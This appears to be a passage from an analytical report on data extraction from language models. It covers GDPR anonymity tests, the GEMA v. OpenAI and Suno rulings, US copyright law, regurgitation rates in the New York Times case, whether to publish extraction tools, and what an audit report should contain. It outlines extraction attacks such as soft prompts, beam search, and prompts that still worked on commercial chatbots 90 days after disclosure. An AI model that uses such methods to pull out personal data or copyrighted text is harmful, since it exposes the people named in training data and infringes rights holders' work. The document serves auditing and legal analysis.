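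The board rejected the idea that such models are always anonymous and told regulators to decide case by case. For a model to count as anonymous, two likelihoods must be "insignificant" for every person whose data the developer used:

- the likelihood that someone extracts that person's data directly from the model, including by probabilistic methods
- the likelihood that someone obtains the data through queries, whether or not they intended to.

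Regulators should consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking into account the cost and time involved, what other information that person might have, and how the technology is developing. They can expect more testing of a model that anyone can download than of one that only employees can use.

The board does not say what likelihood counts as insignificant. But because the standard applies to every person, an average extraction rate cannot show that a model meets it. In the Enron experiments, for example, a low overall rate would have hidden the much higher risk to people whose addresses appeared many times in the training data.

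The board wants regulators to consider direct access to the model as well, so filtering the model's output is not enough either. It also recognises the main limit of any audit, which is that passing tests against well-known attacks is evidence only of resistance to those attacks.

Developers have to document their tests, including who ran them, when, how, how extensively and with what results. If a regulator cannot confirm from these records that the developer took effective measures, it may conclude that the developer has broken the GDPR's accountability rule. Poor audit records can therefore get a developer into legal trouble even if the model leaks nothing.

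Whether a model still holds personal data also matters to companies that use somebody else's model. If the developer trained it unlawfully and it still holds personal data, regulators should ask whether the company using it checked how it was made. If the developer can show that the finished model is anonymous and that running it involves no personal data, the unlawful training should not affect its later use.

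### Song lyrics in Munich

A German court has accepted extraction as proof that a model contains a copyrighted work. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine songs. On 11 November 2025, the Regional Court of Munich upheld GEMA's claims for an injunction, information and damages, according to a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing, *Regional Court of Munich I — 11 November 2025* (2025). The court dismissed a claim that the chatbot had violated personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to the wrong people.

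A court can establish memorisation by comparing the original work with the output from a simple prompt, according to the editors' headnotes to the judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025). The consultancy PwC's *LG München* adds that the judges ruled out coincidence because the song lyrics were long and complex. They considered it irrelevant that the model holds the lyrics only as probabilities, so memorising the lyrics counted as copying even before any user asked for them. Thyagarajan's *ChatGPT output of song lyrics infringes copyright* reports that users' simple prompts did not shift liability from OpenAI to them.

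The court's reasoning about chance is convincing for a whole song but would be weaker for a line or two. In that case, a court would need to know how often the same procedure produces matches with songs the model cannot have seen.

The ruling is not final, and the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists it as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich. In a judgment of 31 July (LG München I, 2026), the lower court also ordered the music generator Suno to stop copying five songs and the chorus of a sixth, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. According to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the judges heard research on extraction and compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also stores a work imperfectly.

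An English court reached the opposite conclusion in 2025, ruling in a case brought by the picture agency Getty Images that Stability AI's image generator was not an infringing copy of Getty's pictures. Lemley and Cooper note that the case involved a different kind of model and different evidence, so the two courts may disagree less about the law than it seems.

### How easily does the work come out?

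American courts have not yet decided whether a model can be a copy of a work. Lemley and Cooper predict that courts will treat a model as a copy only when the work is easy to extract from it. Lemley, a law professor, previously represented AI companies in several of the lawsuits the two discuss.

Under US law, a copy is a physical object that holds a work in a form stable enough for someone to perceive or reproduce it, if necessary with a machine. The storage format does not matter, since a book saved as ones and zeros is still a copy. But courts have little experience with a stored work that can be retrieved on some attempts but not others.

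The first *Harry Potter* novel and *Sandman Slim* are opposite extremes in how much text can be extracted. Llama 3.1 70B produces nearly all of the *Harry Potter* novel every time it is given the same short prompt, so Lemley and Cooper expect a court to find a copy in the model. Thousands of attempts failed to extract any significant part of *Sandman Slim*, and they see no copy of it in any meaningful legal sense, at least on current evidence.

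The difficult cases lie in between. Suppose a passage comes out once in 1,000 attempts. The model generated the other 999 replies on the spot, so it seems odd to say that only the remaining one was stored. A program can also be used to produce a text without containing it, as when someone types a novel in Microsoft Word.

Lemley and Cooper also give the best reply to this argument. A passage with a probability of 1 in 1,000 is clearly special if every alternative has a probability of around 1 in 100 million. They still conclude, tentatively, that a work that takes a great many attempts to extract is not present in the model as a copy, which they compare to having the ingredients but not the finished product.

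This standard is stricter than the one for memorisation. Cooper and Grimmelmann require only that the model's probability of generating a near-exact copy be too high for coincidence. A work can count as memorised and still be too hard to extract to count as a copy in court.

How easily a work can be extracted from a model depends on the search method, which is a weakness of using ease of extraction as a legal test. Beam search can often find a passage in one run even if random sampling would produce it only once in 1,000 attempts. A better search method could therefore turn a model from a lawful product into an infringing copy without any change to its weights. Lemley and Cooper accept that the answer may change as methods improve, and call the likely state of the law unsatisfying as policy.

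Finding a copy in a model would not necessarily make the developer liable. Courts ignore trivial copying, such as a picture briefly visible in the background of a film. Lemley and Cooper think courts might also ignore a copy that nobody can practically get out of the model. A court could also rule that the copy is fair use, as two federal judges did in 2025 for training language models.

If neither defence succeeds, copying part of a work can be enough to infringe, and a court can order the destruction of infringing copies. Developers of open models would be more exposed than developers of closed models, because every download would make another copy.

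### Twenty-four conversations in 20 million

In the *New York Times* case, the two sides have measured different things. In September 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and five news organisations each asked the judge to rule without a trial. The filings include a now well-known regurgitation rate of 0.00012 per cent. *Explaining regurgitation* (Rijo, 2026) traces this figure to an expert for OpenAI who searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 that reproduced text word for word. The longest passages the experts found had 29 and 43 words.

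The news organisations' own experts reported similarly low rates, from 0.00011 per cent for the *Times* down to 0.000002 per cent for *The Intercept*. The lowest rate equals less than half a conversation in 20 million, so either that expert counted something other than whole conversations or the published figure is wrong.

The rate of 0.00012 per cent is reasonably precise: if the conversations are a random sample, 24 cases are compatible with a true figure of about 15 to 36 in 20 million. It is useful for estimating how much copied text reached readers. On a service that handles 100 million conversations a day, about 120 would contain some. But the rate is almost useless for estimating how much the model has memorised, because most conversations with ChatGPT have nothing to do with an old newspaper article and so give the model no occasion to reproduce one. The rate also applies to the finished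 product, whose filters may block some memorised text.

Another test used prompts about 710 of the disputed works and found no copied text in more than 68,000 outputs. If the outputs were independent, this limits the rate for such prompts to at most about 0.004 per cent. That limit is over 30 times the rate in the conversation logs, so the test rules out less than the 24 cases do, even though it found no copying.

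The news organisations' experts also searched deliberately, using more than 250 million prompts. According to Rijo, they got partial copies of fewer than 2.6 per cent of the disputed works, and on average less than 4.4 per cent of each work's text. They used unreleased models and settings available only to programmers, so these figures do not describe the ordinary chatbot either. A judge should look at the logs to find out how many readers replaced a subscription with ChatGPT. The deliberate search is better evidence of what the model contains, although it too can miss memorised text.

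### Should researchers publish extraction tools?

A method that measures leaks can also cause them. Zhang and colleagues published the code for their soft-prompt method, but masked the names, phone numbers and email addresses in their printed example. They present their results as a reason to develop practical defences. Researchers who extracted books from four commercial models warned the companies, which gave them time to act, but the procedure still worked on some systems 90 days later.

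The best argument for publishing is that other people can find mistakes. Because the code for the compression test was public, Cooper and colleagues could run it, and they found that many of its reported successes were not real. Regulators also depend on published work, since the EDPB expects developers to test against state-of-the-art attacks.

The best argument against publishing is that some models cannot be repaired. A company can change a chatbot on its own servers, but not the copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. A finished soft prompt or adapter is also much easier to use than to develop. Publication could also affect a model's legal status, because a cheap public tool adds to the means that people are "reasonably likely" to use, so a model that once counted as anonymous might no longer do so.

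Researchers can publish an audit's measurement procedure, controls and error rates so that other people can check it. Checking seldom requires real people's details or a prompt that still works on a product in use, so researchers can withhold these and let an independent reviewer inspect them privately. This compromise is harder with open models, because anyone who can repeat the measurement can usually repeat the extraction as well.

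### What to look for in an audit report

A statement such as "we tested the model and found no memorised personal data" supports almost no conclusion. A useful audit report answers at least these questions:

- What access did the auditor have, and for how long?
- Which system did they test? The report should give the exact version and date, and state whether filters and web search were on. As Rijo points out, text that a chatbot has just fetched from a website looks the same as text from its weights.
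- What was the procedure? For memorised text, this includes the source of the passages, the lengths of prefix and suffix, the decoding rule and how close a match had to be. For harmful replies, it includes the source of the questions, the judge and its threshold.
- What were the controls, and what did the same procedure find in them?
- What was the query budget, including failed attempts and the work of developing the prompts?
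- How often does the test raise a false alarm, and how often does it miss material that somebody planted?
- Which attacker does the test represent, and which methods did the auditor leave out?

A few sentences can convey a lot about an audit, as in this invented example. In May, an outside team with access to token probabilities tested version 2.1 of a company's model, without filters. They scored 5,000 customer emails from the training data and 5,000 similar emails written later, using 50-token prefixes and suffixes. At a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, 40 of the training emails passed the test for memorisation, compared with about five expected by chance. The most easily extracted of the 40 had a generation probability of 1 in 20,000.

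The company can work out from this that someone who already has the first 50 tokens of that email and makes 1,000 attempts has about a 5 per cent chance of getting the next 50. A regulator can ask whether an attacker could realistically make 1,000 attempts, and whether a 5 per cent chance matters to the customer who wrote the email. Both can also see what the team did not test, including longer prefixes, soft prompts and version 2.2.
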